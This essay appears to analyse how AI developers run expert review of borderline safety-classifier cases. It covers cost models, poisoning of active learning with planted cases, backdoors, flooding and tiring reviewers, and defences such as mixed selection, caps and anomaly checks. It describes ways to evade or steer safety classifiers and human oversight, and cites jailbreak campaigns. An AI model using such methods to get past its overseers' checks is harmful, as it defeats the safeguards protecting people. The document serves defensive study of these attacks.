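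These intermediate steps are useful while an account waits for expert review, because a temporary restriction harms a legitimate user less than a ban and still limits the damage if the suspicion is correct. OpenAI admits that account enforcement is a coarse tool and that its systems may flag valuable defensive work. Experts also can't go back and review some conversations. Under its zero-data-retention agreements with some business customers, OpenAI screens the model's answers for biological and chemical risk but doesn't keep them.

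### Reviewing a safety margin or blocking it

Anthropic reroutes doubtful biology requests from Fable 5 to Opus 5 without expert review. It launched Fable 5 with a very wide safety margin because waiting for the classifier to improve would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

Suppose a margin contains 10,000 requests, of which ten are harmful. A false block still counts as a loss of 20 and a review as a loss of 5, and the experts are 95% accurate. Rerouting a harmless request counts as a loss of only 4, because the user still gets an answer from a capable model. The table leaves out waiting times and assumes at first that the weaker model is useless to an attacker.

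| Action | Total cost if a miss costs 10,000 | Total cost if a miss costs 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Block everything | 199,800 | 199,800 |
| Have experts review everything | 64,990 | 109,990 |
| Reroute everything | 39,960 | 39,960 |

Expert review is better than a plain block at either price, but rerouting costs less than both. A wrongly rerouted request costs 4 and a review costs 5, so the review costs more than the mistake it would prevent. There also aren't enough experts. At 60 cases a day, one team would need 167 working days to read the 10,000 requests.

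The result depends on how safe the weaker model is. Anthropic says that Opus 5 can't help a malicious user as much as Fable 5 can, but it may still help somewhat. If Opus 5 carries a tenth of Fable 5's risk, rerouting costs about 50,000 when a miss costs 10,000, and is still the best choice. When a miss costs 100,000, rerouting costs about 140,000, and expert review becomes cheaper if enough experts are available.

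A developer can also shrink the margin by improving the classifier, as Anthropic did in August 2026. It added exceptions to the classifier's written rules for benign uses, such as interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms and learning biology for a course. Clinicians also get more help from Fable 5 than before. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so the change did little for professional biology research or drug development.

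Anthropic measured an 85% drop in fallbacks. Shrinking the invented margin by the same proportion would release 8,500 of the 10,000 requests and save 34,000 in rerouting costs. If each miss costs 10,000, that is worthwhile as long as no more than three of the ten harmful requests are released. If each miss costs 100,000, a single one would outweigh the savings. Without a recall figure, outsiders can't tell whether the real update saves more than its misses cost.

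Improving the classifier is still a much better use of experts' time than reviewing individual borderline cases. At 5 each, 1,000 training labels cost 5,000, and the improved classifier applies to every later request, while reviewing one borderline case helps one user. A live request is worth expert review when answering it would be unusually dangerous or unusually valuable, because the average costs in the table don't apply to it.

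Reviewing a professional researcher once is often cheaper than reviewing each of their requests. If vetting an organisation costs 500, it pays for itself after preventing 25 false blocks or 125 reroutings. Anthropic now has a Life Sciences Verification Program that gives professionals more permissive biology safeguards, and OpenAI runs similar programmes for biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's vetted biology users can get detailed help with dual-use work, but the system still blocks weaponization. To make approved accounts harder to steal, OpenAI requires individual users of Daybreak Blue to turn on extra account security. Without it, they get only standard access.

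## When the ambiguity has been manufactured

The escalation rules above use a request's score as evidence of how likely the request is to be harmful. That evidence is weaker when someone has written the request to get a particular score. The writer then has some control over which cases reach the experts.

### Who writes these cases

Some people disguise a harmful request to get an answer that the policy forbids. An expert who sees through the disguise will usually label the request harmful, but the expertise this takes varies a lot. If someone has put a plain question inside a story, a language model or a non-specialist can often remove the story, and the question that remains may match hundreds of requests that already have labels. But perhaps only a virologist will notice weapons work presented as vaccine research.

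Red-teamers attack a developer's safeguards with its permission, and bounty hunters do so for a reward or credit. Anthropic takes reports of possible ways around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards through HackerOne, a site where researchers report security flaws. A good report explains what the tester did, which saves the expert time. But these cases are a poor guide to real traffic, because testers look for gaps nobody has reported yet, while criminals will readily use known ones. Twenty testers could also spend a month on a weakness that no ordinary user has found.

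Other people may have no interest in the answer and send harmless requests that look suspicious in order to use up reviewers' time, or to shift the classifier's boundary through reviewers' labels. Both tactics can work even if experts label every case correctly.

A request to find the weak points in a login page could come from a thief, a paid tester or someone who just wants a security specialist to spend ten minutes reviewing the request. The text alone often doesn't show which of them wrote it.

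### Planted cases with correct labels

Researchers first studied the problem in spam filters. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker with access to only 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. Active learning makes this kind of attack harder, because a planted case has no effect until the selection rule picks it. But with uncertainty sampling it is only slightly harder, because an attacker who knows the current boundary also knows which cases the rule will pick.

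In *Adversarial Active Learning*, Brad Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2014) used this weakness to attack a simple learner. David Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017) criticised the attack in *Adversarial Learning* and ran their own version. By their account, the 2014 attacker added one case near the boundary in each round, choosing the one that would reduce accuracy most once labelled. The attacker knew the selection rule, the exact boundary after every label and the true distribution of both classes. David Miller's group called it wholly unrealistic to assume that the attacker knew this distribution, which even the developer never knows.

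They also argued that the 2014 attack worked only because the labeller could mislabel planted cases, though they admitted that the earlier paper was not very clear about this. Their own experiment tested whether an attack could succeed when every label was correct.

#### The bell-shaped classes

They drew 105 cases from each of two bell-shaped distributions on a plane, both with a standard deviation of 1. One was centred two units to the left of the vertical axis and the other two units to the right. The best possible boundary is the vertical axis, which leaves about 2.3% of cases on the wrong side. The learner was a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a straight line. It started with five labelled cases from each class and used ten more cases to estimate its probabilities. The other 190 formed the pool. The learner then selected one case at a time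 for labelling and retrained after each label. The labeller always assigned the class given by the best boundary.

The attacker had all the information the learner had. In each round, the attacker added one made-up case exactly on the learner's current boundary, choosing the case whose label should help the learner least.

Miller and colleagues compared uncertainty sampling and random selection with two other rules. Expected utility, which is related to expected error reduction, selected the case whose label was expected to improve the classifier's probabilities most across all the data. Mixed selection used expected utility with probability p and uncertainty sampling otherwise.

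Pure uncertainty sampling picked the planted case every time. In a single demonstration run, the learner's decision boundary tilted away from the vertical even though every label was correct. With only ten starting labels, a few odd points are enough to tilt it.

Over ten trials with different starting labels, the attack reduced average accuracy for about the first 15 queries. The learner then recovered. By then its boundary was close to the best one, so the cases planted on it were useful examples of where the two classes meet.

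#### The handwritten digits

The second task was to tell handwritten fives from sixes in 784-pixel images. It had the same numbers of starting labels, pool cases and trials (ten) as the first. The attack delayed learning for much longer, probably because it takes 784 numbers to fix a flat boundary between these images, compared with two for a straight line on a plane, so the boundary can be wrong in many more ways.

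| Selection rule | With planted cases | Without planted cases |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | Worst of all | Best of all |
| Expected utility only | Fastest start, then settled on a poorer boundary | Fastest start, then settled on a poorer boundary |
| Random | Did well | Did poorly |
| Mixed | Resisted the attack, most strongly at p = 0.75 | Similar for every value of p |

Mixed selection therefore protected the learner and did little harm when nobody was attacking. At p = 0.75, uncertainty sampling chooses only a quarter of the cases. Expected utility chooses the rest, and it can hardly ever pick the planted cases, because the attacker chose them for having the lowest expected utility. Miller and colleagues kept some uncertainty sampling in the mixture because it is good at discovering unknown kinds of case in the pool. When used alone, expected utility chose many cases from one class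 on the bell-shaped data, which left the learner biased.

The "correct" labels in the digit task should be treated with caution because some of the planted images were a five and a six laid on top of each other. The labeller, another support vector machine trained on the whole collection, had to choose one. A person would have said the image was neither. Similarly, an expert who can mark a safety case "undecidable" can keep it out of the training data, but will still have spent time reading it.

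#### Whether the labeller has to make mistakes

The 2017 results show that an attacker can slow down a learner even when every label is correct. But Miller and colleagues thought that wrong labels would probably make the damage last, whereas correct labels only delayed the learner. David Miller's later survey, *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019), describes the 2014 attack as one that works if the labels are somewhat noisy.

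The 2017 paper treats frequent mislabelling as unrealistic. That is fair for digits, but much less so for safety cases close to the boundary. The clinicians in OpenAI's mental health review, for example, disagreed about roughly a quarter of the responses. Even in the bell-shaped example, it is unclear what counts as a correct label. A quarter of a unit to the right of the best boundary, 27% of real cases come from the left-hand class, so a labeller who reported each case's true class would contradict the boundary on those cases. A safety team whose experts often disagree should therefore worry about lasting damage as well as a slow start.

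### From small linear models to current classifiers

The 2017 experiment shows how planted cases can do harm, but its numbers are weak evidence of how much harm they would do to a classifier built on a language model. The experiment's learner retrained after every label, while a safety team labels hundreds of cases before it retrains, so an attacker would have to get many planted cases into a batch. The experiment's attacker could also put a case at any point in the space, even if the resulting image was a blur of two digits. Someone attacking a text classifier has to write text, and there may be no sensible request at the point they want.

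Many current safety classifiers are large pretrained networks with a small new part trained on top. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning* (2021) attacked active learning on systems of this design, using images and audio. In 94.8% of selections, the attacker controlled which cases were selected for labeling, even when clean cases outnumbered planted ones by 50 to 1.

In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked neural networks that classify images. Their attacker wanted to create a backdoor rather than lower accuracy in general. A backdoor is a hidden pattern that makes the classifier misjudge any image containing it. To create one, the attacker needs the network to train on images with the pattern. The planted images looked ordinary and all had correct labels.

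In the test on small colour photographs, planted images made up 0.5% of the pool. In the first round, entropy selection picked 89% of them when the attacker had acted to raise the network's uncertainty about them, and 24% when the attacker had not. Random selection picked about 1%. After ten rounds, the hidden pattern worked 44% of the time with entropy selection and 16% with random selection. In the attacker's best setting, it worked 94% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary images did not fall, so a team that watched only its usual test scores would not have noticed the attack.

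These results depended on the attacker having a copy of the network. When Zhi and colleagues prepared the planted images on a different network, entropy selection picked them no more often than random selection did. Networks with similar accuracy were uncertain about different images. Developers therefore get some protection from keeping their classifier private, but they lose it if they deploy a public guard model unchanged.

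An outsider who can send requests and see the results can still learn something about a classifier, though less than someone with a copy of it. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, studied systems in which a fast model screens web traffic and passes suspicious requests to a slower model or a person. One fast model, a commercial service called Jev, returns a probability. A search guided by that probability got 43% of attacks past Jev within 300 queries each. This success was partly luck, because Jev's answers vary. When the researchers resent the requests that had got through, Jev escalated them in 60% of its answers. A safety classifier that shows users only whether it blocked them gives a search much less information.

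*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) analyzes an adversary who corrupts a fixed share of the pool, possibly including the labels, and effectively knows which cases the learner will select. In the theoretical worst case, the adversary can make the learner go through every corrupted case before it reaches a clean one. If 1% of a pool of a million requests were corrupted, experts would have to label 10,000 corrupted cases first, which would take about 33 weeks at 300 a week. A real attacker is unlikely to know that much, but the calculation shows how badly a predictable selection rule can fail.

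### Whether disguised requests deserve labels

The argument for labelling disguised requests anyway is strong. If someone words a question about a toxin so that it scores just below the threshold, and the system answers it, the classifier has made a real error in live traffic. If the trick works, people will use it again. The true decision boundary is the same for the disguised question as for the plain one, so a classifier that recognises only the plain one has not learned that boundary.

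Miller and colleagues (2017) similarly write that when a person and a classifier disagree about an attacker's example, the classifier has an opportunity to learn. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, built a training method on this idea. They wanted a classifier that would filter out text in which someone gets injured. People used a software tool to help them search for the classifier's failures, and the researchers trained it on the failures found. They chose this method because they considered average accuracy the wrong goal when a single failure could be catastrophic.

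The opposite view is that many attack cases are hard without being informative. *SAGE* (2025), a study of systems that detect network intrusions, compared several selection rules under attack. The rule that usually did best combines entropy with an estimate of whether a case belongs to an unfamiliar kind. *SAGE* attributes this partly to the rule avoiding adversarial cases that are difficult but uninformative. That is an interpretation of the scores, since the comparison measured how well each rule worked, not how informative each case was.

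Each view can be right about some cases. The value of an expert label on a disguised request depends on whether experts agree about the request, whether the same pattern will come back, and whether the label helps classify ordinary requests.

#### Agreement

If two experts recognize what a disguised request is asking for and both label it harmful, only the classifier was uncertain, and the label should go into the training data. The developer should treat the case as an ordinary policy question, which the disguise had obscured, if the experts still disagree once they understand the request.

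Experts sometimes can't tell what a text is asking for, even though a language model may be able to, for example when the request is in a code or a rare language. The model's answer then matters more than the request. An expert who reads detailed instructions for making a toxin can label the exchange harmful without understanding the request.

#### Recurrence

A label is more useful if the same disguise keeps appearing. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards, includes scores for breadth, or how many different tasks the technique works on, and discoverability, or how easily an attacker could obtain it. A technique that works on a single software vulnerability scores 0 for breadth, and one that is already public gets the full score for discoverability. The scale measures severity rather than frequency, but a broad, public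 technique is also more likely to reappear.

Counting similar requests in the traffic is more direct, but anyone can inflate the count with a script that sends thousands of them. The number of unrelated accounts using a technique is harder to fake, so a technique that 40 unrelated accounts have used deserves a label before one that a single account has used 4,000 times.

#### Transfer to ordinary cases

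Kisielewicz and colleagues give evidence on both sides. They removed one type of web attack at a time from all the data used to fit a detector, then measured what share of those attacks it passed on for closer inspection. When they removed path traversal, in which an attacker tries to reach files outside the permitted folder, a detector based on the small language model ModernBERT passed on between 50% and 81% of these attacks over ten training runs. When its training data included path traversal, it passed on nearly all of the same requests. Labels for a trick that people really use can therefore greatly increase how many of those attacks get closer inspection.

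In the same runs, the detector gave 37% to 60% of the unfamiliar attacks a probability below 0.05. Uncertainty sampling would never have sent those attacks to an expert. When a disguised request scores near the threshold, the disguise has often only partly worked, so labelling that request may do little to help the classifier detect the most effective disguises.

Training on attacks can also lead a classifier to judge requests by their form instead of their content. Kisielewicz and colleagues took requests that exploit recent vulnerabilities and made them harmless by replacing the attack in each with a legitimate value, leaving the form unchanged. Detectors trained on older exploits still flagged half or more of these harmless requests. They had partly learned to recognize what a vulnerability scanner's requests look like, regardless of what they contain. A biology classifier could make the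 same mistake. If its training data contains many questions about toxins hidden in fiction, it may start to block harmless requests from novelists.

A developer can check for this by training the classifier with and without the new labels, then comparing the two versions on ordinary harmful requests and on harmless lookalikes. If the version with the new labels catches only the disguise it trained on and blocks more lookalikes, the labels may have done more harm than good.

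### The Fable 5 redeployment

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. On June 12 the US government put export controls on it after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and the model came back the next day.

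Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the Amazon researchers used prompts to get the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models. Several weaker ones, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

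Anthropic called the behaviour "a borderline case for Fable 5's safeguards", meaning that the technique had got no further than the safety margin. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Experts did not agree about how serious the case was. Stan (2026) reports in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* that the government had responded with export controls, and that roughly 100 cybersecurity leaders demanded it reverse them because they hurt defenders. Those leaders opposed the controls, but they might have disagreed among themselves about how to label the case. Anthropic's categories also leave room for doubt about the label. Finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find counts as low-risk dual use, which Anthropic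 blocks only in part, as a precaution. Developing exploits counts as high-risk dual use, which it intends to block. The Amazon report included both, and much weaker models could write the exploit.

It is also unclear how often the pattern would have recurred, because Anthropic published no figure for how many users had tried the technique. The technique could unlock routine defensive work, which would have made it attractive to defenders as well as attackers, so a high count would not have proved that misuse was common.

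The effect on ordinary requests was at least partly bad. Suppose the new classifier reroutes an extra 0.1% of a million harmless coding requests a day, and each rerouting counts as a loss of 4, as in the earlier example. The total loss is 4,000 a day. If a miss counts as a loss of 100, the value used earlier for a port scan, the classifier must prevent 40 misses a day to break even. If a miss counts as 10,000, preventing two every five days is enough. By Anthropic's own description, the reported behaviour was much closer to the port scan.

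Anthropic did not say how large the real increase in false flags was, or whether it had widened the safety margin as well as changing the training data. The labels may therefore account for only part of the increase. This calculation also leaves out an incentive Anthropic had to close the gap, since its best public model had been unavailable for almost three weeks.

The increase in false flags need not be permanent. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, cut the number of blocked requests by 55% in early testing. According to Anthropic, the new safeguards are no weaker than those of the model before it. A developer that has to fix a gap in its safeguards within days can block too much at first and have experts label similar but harmless requests afterwards. Those later labels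 may well be more useful than further examples of the attack, because they train the classifier on which requests it should not block.

### Attempts to exhaust or steer reviewers

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of anyone trying to exhaust or steer the expert review behind an AI safety classifier. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because developers publish little about their review queues and a flood of odd but harmless requests could be mistaken for an ordinary rise in volume.

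The closest documented case is a series of attacks on Gmail's spam classifier. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes at least four large malicious attempts to skew the classifier between late November 2017 and early 2018. Spammers reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" so that the filter would learn to let similar ones through. An expert reviewer would have corrected these false user labels, so the attacks are a closer precedent for guardrails that learn from user reports, like the one Kim and colleagues built, than for an expert queue.

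Spammers also have a motive that most people attacking a safety classifier lack, because they send so many messages that even a small shift in the filter is profitable. Someone who wants one dangerous answer would have to send suspicious requests for weeks, wait for the developer to retrain, and avoid being banned in the meantime. A group that wants to discredit a developer's safeguards, or just to cause trouble, might prefer to exhaust the reviewers, because that doesn't depend on what the classifier learns.

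Exhausting the reviewers is at least technically possible. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) lists flooding among the ways someone might attack the people and systems that supervise AI. Kisielewicz and colleagues tested flooding on Clef, a screening model from the internet company Cloudflare, by altering harmless requests to look unusual. Clef escalated 97% of them. If such a model sent cases straight to an expert team that reads 60 a day, 62 of these requests would fill the team's day. Developers such as OpenAI put a reasoning model in between, so most of the requests would have to get past that as well.

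The damage could go beyond lost time. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulated a reviewer who tires while approving or rejecting an AI agent's actions, and an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. When the system escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless ones were enough to give the malicious action a 40% chance of approval, because the tired reviewer had begun to approve without checking. With more harmless actions, the chance rose towards 80%. When the system escalated only 26% of routine actions, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless ones, but by 250 it worked as well as it had at the 88% rate. The figures depend on how the simulation models fatigue, and nobody has measured this effect in virologists or clinicians.

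A developer can't solve the problem by refusing every request that looks unusual. Kisielewicz and colleagues point out that blatant attacks are easy to block or slow down before they reach reviewers, but harmless requests that look strange are not, because real customers send them too.

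## Checking and protecting the expert queue

Experts can't always tell whether someone planted a strange request to waste their time. The developer can still record which cases get expert labels and limit how many of those cases come from any one source.

Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a month and its experts can label 1,000 of them. The uncertain band, made up of requests that score near the operating threshold, contains 10,000 requests. Ordinary users wrote 4,000 of these, and an attacker planted the other 6,000 as 12 clusters of 500 near-copies. The table compares three ways of choosing the 1,000 cases to label.

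| Selection | Planted cases labelled | Ordinary uncertain cases labelled | Planted cases labelled if they score closest to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain cases only | About 600 | About 400 | 1,000 |
| 30% random, 30% high-score, 40% uncertain | About 240 | About 160 | 400 |
| Same split, at most 10 cases per cluster | At most 120 | At least 280 | 120 |

The two middle columns assume that planted and ordinary cases are evenly mixed within the band, so 60% of the labels used there go to planted cases. Splitting the budget reduces the loss because 300 random draws from 10 million requests would include only 0.18 planted cases on average, and no planted case scores high enough for the high-score stream. The cap then frees labels for ordinary cases, as long as those cases belong to at least 28 clusters.

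The last column shows the result when the selection rule always takes the cases nearest the threshold and the attacker can place requests exactly there. The cap still limits the loss to 120, as long as the clustering groups the near-copies together.

A real developer doesn't know how many cases an attacker has planted, if any, and has to look for signs in its own records.

### Disagreement between experts

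The developer should have two experts independently label a sample from each stream and record how often they disagree. If disagreement in the uncertain stream rises well above its usual level, someone may be writing cases to confuse the reviewers.

But high disagreement in that stream is normal, because the selection rule picks hard cases. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of guessing speakers' attributes from text, oversampled cases where a language model's prediction differed from the existing label. The resulting set had many ambiguous or possibly mislabelled examples, though no attacker was involved. People also disagree a lot on ordinary material. Hakimi and colleagues measured their crowd workers' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of labellers. Alpha was 0.49 on 200 comments labelled by six people and 0.43 on 950 labelled by three. Each stream's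 past disagreement is therefore a better baseline than any fixed number.

An unusually low disagreement rate can also be a bad sign. Suppose experts disagree on 30% of ordinary uncertain cases but only 2% of planted ones, which the classifier scores as uncertain but a person can easily see are harmless. Disagreement in the uncertain stream would then fall from 30% to about 13%. The experts would seem to be doing better even though they were spending most of their time on worthless cases.

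An unclear policy can raise disagreement too. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a way to check for this, in which several language models label the same cases and the developer calculates how strongly each category is associated with disagreement. No expert has to read the cases, so the developer can check thousands from every stream. If the models also disagree about toxin questions in the random stream, the policy on toxins is a more likely cause than an attack. The scores don't show which models are wrong.

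### Shares by account and by cluster

For each batch, the developer should record what share of the labels went to the ten largest accounts and the ten largest clusters, and how many accounts contributed to each cluster. With the uncapped split above, each planted cluster would take about 20 labels, and the 12 together would take nearly a quarter of the budget. If a few accounts wrote everything in those clusters, the developer has a strong reason to investigate.

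A large cluster can also come from a news event, as when Anthropic's nuclear classifier flagged conversations about the Middle East. Other possible sources are a university class working on the same assignment or a popular app that has started adding the same paragraph to every request.

Sometimes the selection rule itself causes the concentration. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) tested selection rules on text labelled by emotion, where some emotions are much rarer than others. Without a rule to keep batches varied, BALD selected too many examples of the rare emotions and performed badly, while entropy and random selection performed better. A developer who uses BALD and sees a sudden concentration should rerun the selection with another rule. If the cluster disappears from the top of the list, BALD may be the cause.

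Accounts are an unreliable way to count people. One company's account may carry requests from thousands of users, so OpenAI introduced a safety_identifier field with GPT-5 that lets developers tell their end users apart. One person may also have many accounts, which OpenAI tries to detect when it bans people for seeking help with biological weapons. If the attacker in the example had spread the 6,000 requests over 600 accounts, each account would have sent only ten.

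### Matches in the random stream

Simply comparing how common a pattern is in the queue and in ordinary traffic does not show whether someone planted it. When the queue contains only uncertain cases, experts label 10% of the band but only 0.01% of all requests. Every pattern in the band, planted or not, is therefore about 1,000 times as common in the queue as in traffic.

Recording how widely the pattern's scores are spread is more useful. The developer can take 100,000 random requests and use embeddings to count those that resemble a queued cluster, without any expert labels. A planted cluster of 500 would have about five matches, nearly all in the uncertain band. If ordinary users instead sent 20,000 requests on some subject and 500 fell in the band, the same sample would contain about 200 matches, with only five in the band. Ordinary users word their questions in many ways, and most of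 their questions get clear scores.

A cluster found only near the threshold is suspicious but may still be worth reviewing, because someone who tunes a dangerous request until it just gets through will produce the same pattern. Experts should read a few cases from such a cluster before the developer discards the rest.

### Gain per 100 labels

The developer should also measure how much each batch improves the classifier on a held-out test set, at a fixed false-positive rate, and divide the gain by the number of labels. The test cases should be drawn at random with known probabilities. If they came from the uncertain band instead, 60% would be planted, and the score would mostly measure how well the classifier handled the attacker's requests. Miller and colleagues warn in their 2019 survey that an attacker may poison the test data to make the accuracy estimate wrong.

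Suppose the test set contains 100 harmful cases. After a batch of 1,000 labels, the new classifier catches nine that the old one missed, and misses three that the old one caught. Recall has risen by 6 percentage points, or 0.6 points per 100 labels. But if the two classifiers were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 15% of the time. One disappointing batch is therefore weak evidence, and the developer should look at the trend over several batches.

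The developer can measure how much a stream contributed to the gain by retraining without its labels. If leaving out the 400 labels on uncertain cases lowers recall by only 0.4 points, they contributed 0.1 points per 100 labels. This could mean that most of them went to planted cases, that the classifier has little left to learn, that experts disagree over an unclear policy, or that the test set contains too few cases of the kind the classifier learned about. Comparing the result with the cluster shares helps to separate these explanations, since a mature classifier would not explain a queue full of near-copies.

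### Second readings

Experts should occasionally label the same case twice, a few weeks apart, without seeing their earlier label or the classifier's score. If an expert mislabels 5% of cases each time, and the errors are independent, the two labels will differ on about 9.5% of cases, or about four in a sample of 40. Twelve differences would suggest that the expert was guessing on many of the cases.

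An expert may reverse a verdict because the policy changed between the readings, because they learned something new about the subject, or because they were tired. Recording the time of each verdict and how many cases the expert had already read that day helps identify tiredness. If the reversals mostly involve verdicts from the end of a long session, that is a reason to shorten the sessions. If they mostly involve one kind of request, at any time of day, the request or the policy is probably confusing. An expert may also remember a striking case and repeat the earlier verdict, so counting reversals can understate how inconsistent the expert is.

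Experts can be consistent and still be wrong, so *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) recommends measuring agreement and also testing experts on cases whose correct answers the developer already knows. An expert who gets 80% of those right can be treated as 80% accurate on similar cases. For safety work, the known cases should include some that looked harmless until a panel adjudicated them, because every expert would score well on a set of obvious cases.

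### Mixed selection and caps

Mixed selection, which worked well in the 2017 experiment by Miller and colleagues, is the easiest defence to adopt, because the developer only has to change how it draws the batch. The developer should also draw at random within the uncertain band, so that an attacker can't guarantee a case a place in the queue by making it score exactly at the threshold.

Mixed selection leaves fewer labels for uncertain cases near the boundary. With no attacker, the 30/30/40 split would provide 400 of these labels instead of 1,000. Mixed selection also protects less if the attacker can write harmless requests that get high scores, because these would also take labels from the high-score stream.

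Caps take slightly more work because the developer has to cluster the requests and link accounts. Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples each user can contribute, or giving each further example from the same user less weight. If the nth example counts as 1/n, for instance, 500 examples from one user together count as about 6.8 examples.

Attackers can respond to caps by spreading their cases across more clusters or accounts. In the example, the cap of 10 per cluster stops helping if the attacker writes 24 clusters instead of 12, because 24 clusters can supply all 240 planted cases. Account caps create demand for more accounts, and Bursztein describes rate limits as a major driver of the black market in accounts and internet addresses.

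Caps can also hide a real surge. If 500 people start using a new trick to get help with malware, the experts will see ten of those requests, the same number as for a cluster of 20. The developer should count requests before applying the cap, show the experts the full size of each cluster, and let them raise the cap. Someone could also hide one dangerous request among 499 harmless near-copies. The cap reduces the chance that an expert sees that request from 4% under the uncapped split to 2%.

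#### The Gray Swan campaign

OpenAI reviewed cases by cluster in 2025, when it tested GPT-5's biological safeguards. Testers on a platform run by the AI security company Gray Swan made 28,367 attempts to get bioweapons help that would score on ten marking schemes. They submitted 277 high-quality reports of successful jailbreaks, or about 1% of attempts. OpenAI sorted the reports into six groups by jailbreak and reviewed ten from each. Its monitor would have blocked the answers in 58 of those 60 reports. The other two were false positives of the marking schemes.

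Reviewing 60 reports instead of 277 cut the reading by 78%. The result is good evidence that the monitor stopped most of what the testers found, but weaker evidence about any single group. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 46 reports, and a random sample of ten with no failures would still be consistent with as many as ten failures in the group. OpenAI didn't publish the group sizes or say how it chose the ten reports.

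Its reviewers also had an easier job than experts working through a review queue would. The testers had already narrowed 28,367 attempts to 277 reports and had a strong incentive to point out what worked, whereas attackers who plant cases in ordinary traffic will not help reviewers sort them.

### An "unknown" label

Experts should be able to mark a case "unknown" after a fixed time, perhaps five minutes, if it fits no category or they can't tell what is being asked. Like the "undecidable" label described earlier, this keeps the case out of the training data. Miller and colleagues suggest the same treatment for a flood of spam emails stuffed with ordinary words. These emails are unusual even for spam, so labelling them "unknown" would keep them from distorting the filter's model of spam.

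An "unknown" label doesn't make the classifier any more certain, so the same kind of case may come back in the next batch. The developer can prevent this by suspending a cluster once several experts have marked its cases "unknown".

But a new kind of threat may also fit no category at first, so someone has to go back to the "unknown" pile every month or so, preferably with a specialist from a different field. In the test set, the developer should report "unknown" cases separately instead of dropping them, because dropping the hardest cases would make the classifier look better than it is.

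### Anomaly checks

An anomaly check automatically looks for requests or accounts that behave unlike normal ones. Bursztein gives an example from 2017, when a rise in the price of bitcoin led people to mine it on Google's cloud computers without paying. Google had not anticipated this, but its anomaly detector detected the change because mining uses a computer very differently from ordinary work.

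How well the check works depends heavily on where the developer applies it. Suppose a detector catches 90% of planted requests and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. Applied to all 10 million requests, it would flag about 105,000, and only 5% of those would be planted. Applied to the uncertain band alone, it would flag 5,400 planted requests and 40 ordinary ones. The figure of 40 is probably too low, because ordinary requests in the band tend to be unusual too. If the detector flagged 20% of them, the experts would lose 800 ordinary cases, perhaps including many from people who write in rare languages or work on new research.

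Attackers who know about the check can avoid it. The 2019 survey describes an attack that packed its planted examples closely together so they no longer looked like outliers. This evades a detector but makes the examples easy to cluster, so a cap would limit them. Using both defences forces the attacker to write requests that are both varied and ordinary-looking, which takes far more effort than running a script.

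Anomaly checks can also find backdoors, which leave the usual test scores unchanged. In one of the survey's experiments, the attacker changed one pixel in each of 1,000 pictures of planes and labelled them as birds. Miller and colleagues grouped the training images by how the network represented them, blurred each image slightly, and discarded any group in which blurring often changed the network's output. Across six strengths of attack, this found 96% to 99% of the planted images and wrongly discarded at most 0.4% of the clean ones. After retraining, the backdoor almost never worked. But the planted images were mislabelled, so the method might do worse against correctly labelled ones like those Zhi and colleagues used.

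A safety team could try something similar with text by rewording each request in a cluster without changing its meaning. If someone tuned a request to score near the threshold, rewording it will probably move the score away, while a truly borderline request should stay close. This would need testing first, because Lek and colleagues found that guard models can reverse their classification of ordinary prompts when a phrase is moved.

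### A separate budget for red-team cases

Red-team exercises can produce hundreds of unusual cases in a week. If these go into the main queue, they displace ordinary cases and make every check above harder to interpret. A separate budget for red-team cases, perhaps 50 labels per batch, keeps them from crowding out the rest. The developer should also mark each label with its source and exclude red-team cases from any estimate of ordinary traffic.

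Testers can be expensive. In another test of GPT-5, OpenAI hired 19 people with biology doctorates, who reported 46 potential jailbreaks after about 380 hours of work. Three reports contained information that OpenAI considered practically useful for developing bioweapons, and its monitor would have blocked all three. At the $150 an hour assumed earlier for a virologist, the work would have cost about $57,000, or $19,000 for each of those three reports.

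A fixed budget wastes some expert time when no exercise is running, and it can delay urgent findings when one is. The developer should therefore let a serious report go straight to an expert even after the budget has run out. Separate treatment also works only for testers who identify themselves, because unannounced testers will look like any other attacker in the main queue.

### Delayed retraining and rollback

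The most demanding defence is to wait before using new labels. The developer holds each batch for a week or two, trains a candidate classifier on it, and runs the candidate alongside the current classifier without letting the candidate block anything. Bursztein recommends this comparison and a fixed set of known attacks and normal content that every new classifier must classify correctly before launch. If the two classifiers disagree on 3,000 of 10 million cases and 2,500 of those concern one subject, an expert should look at that subject first.

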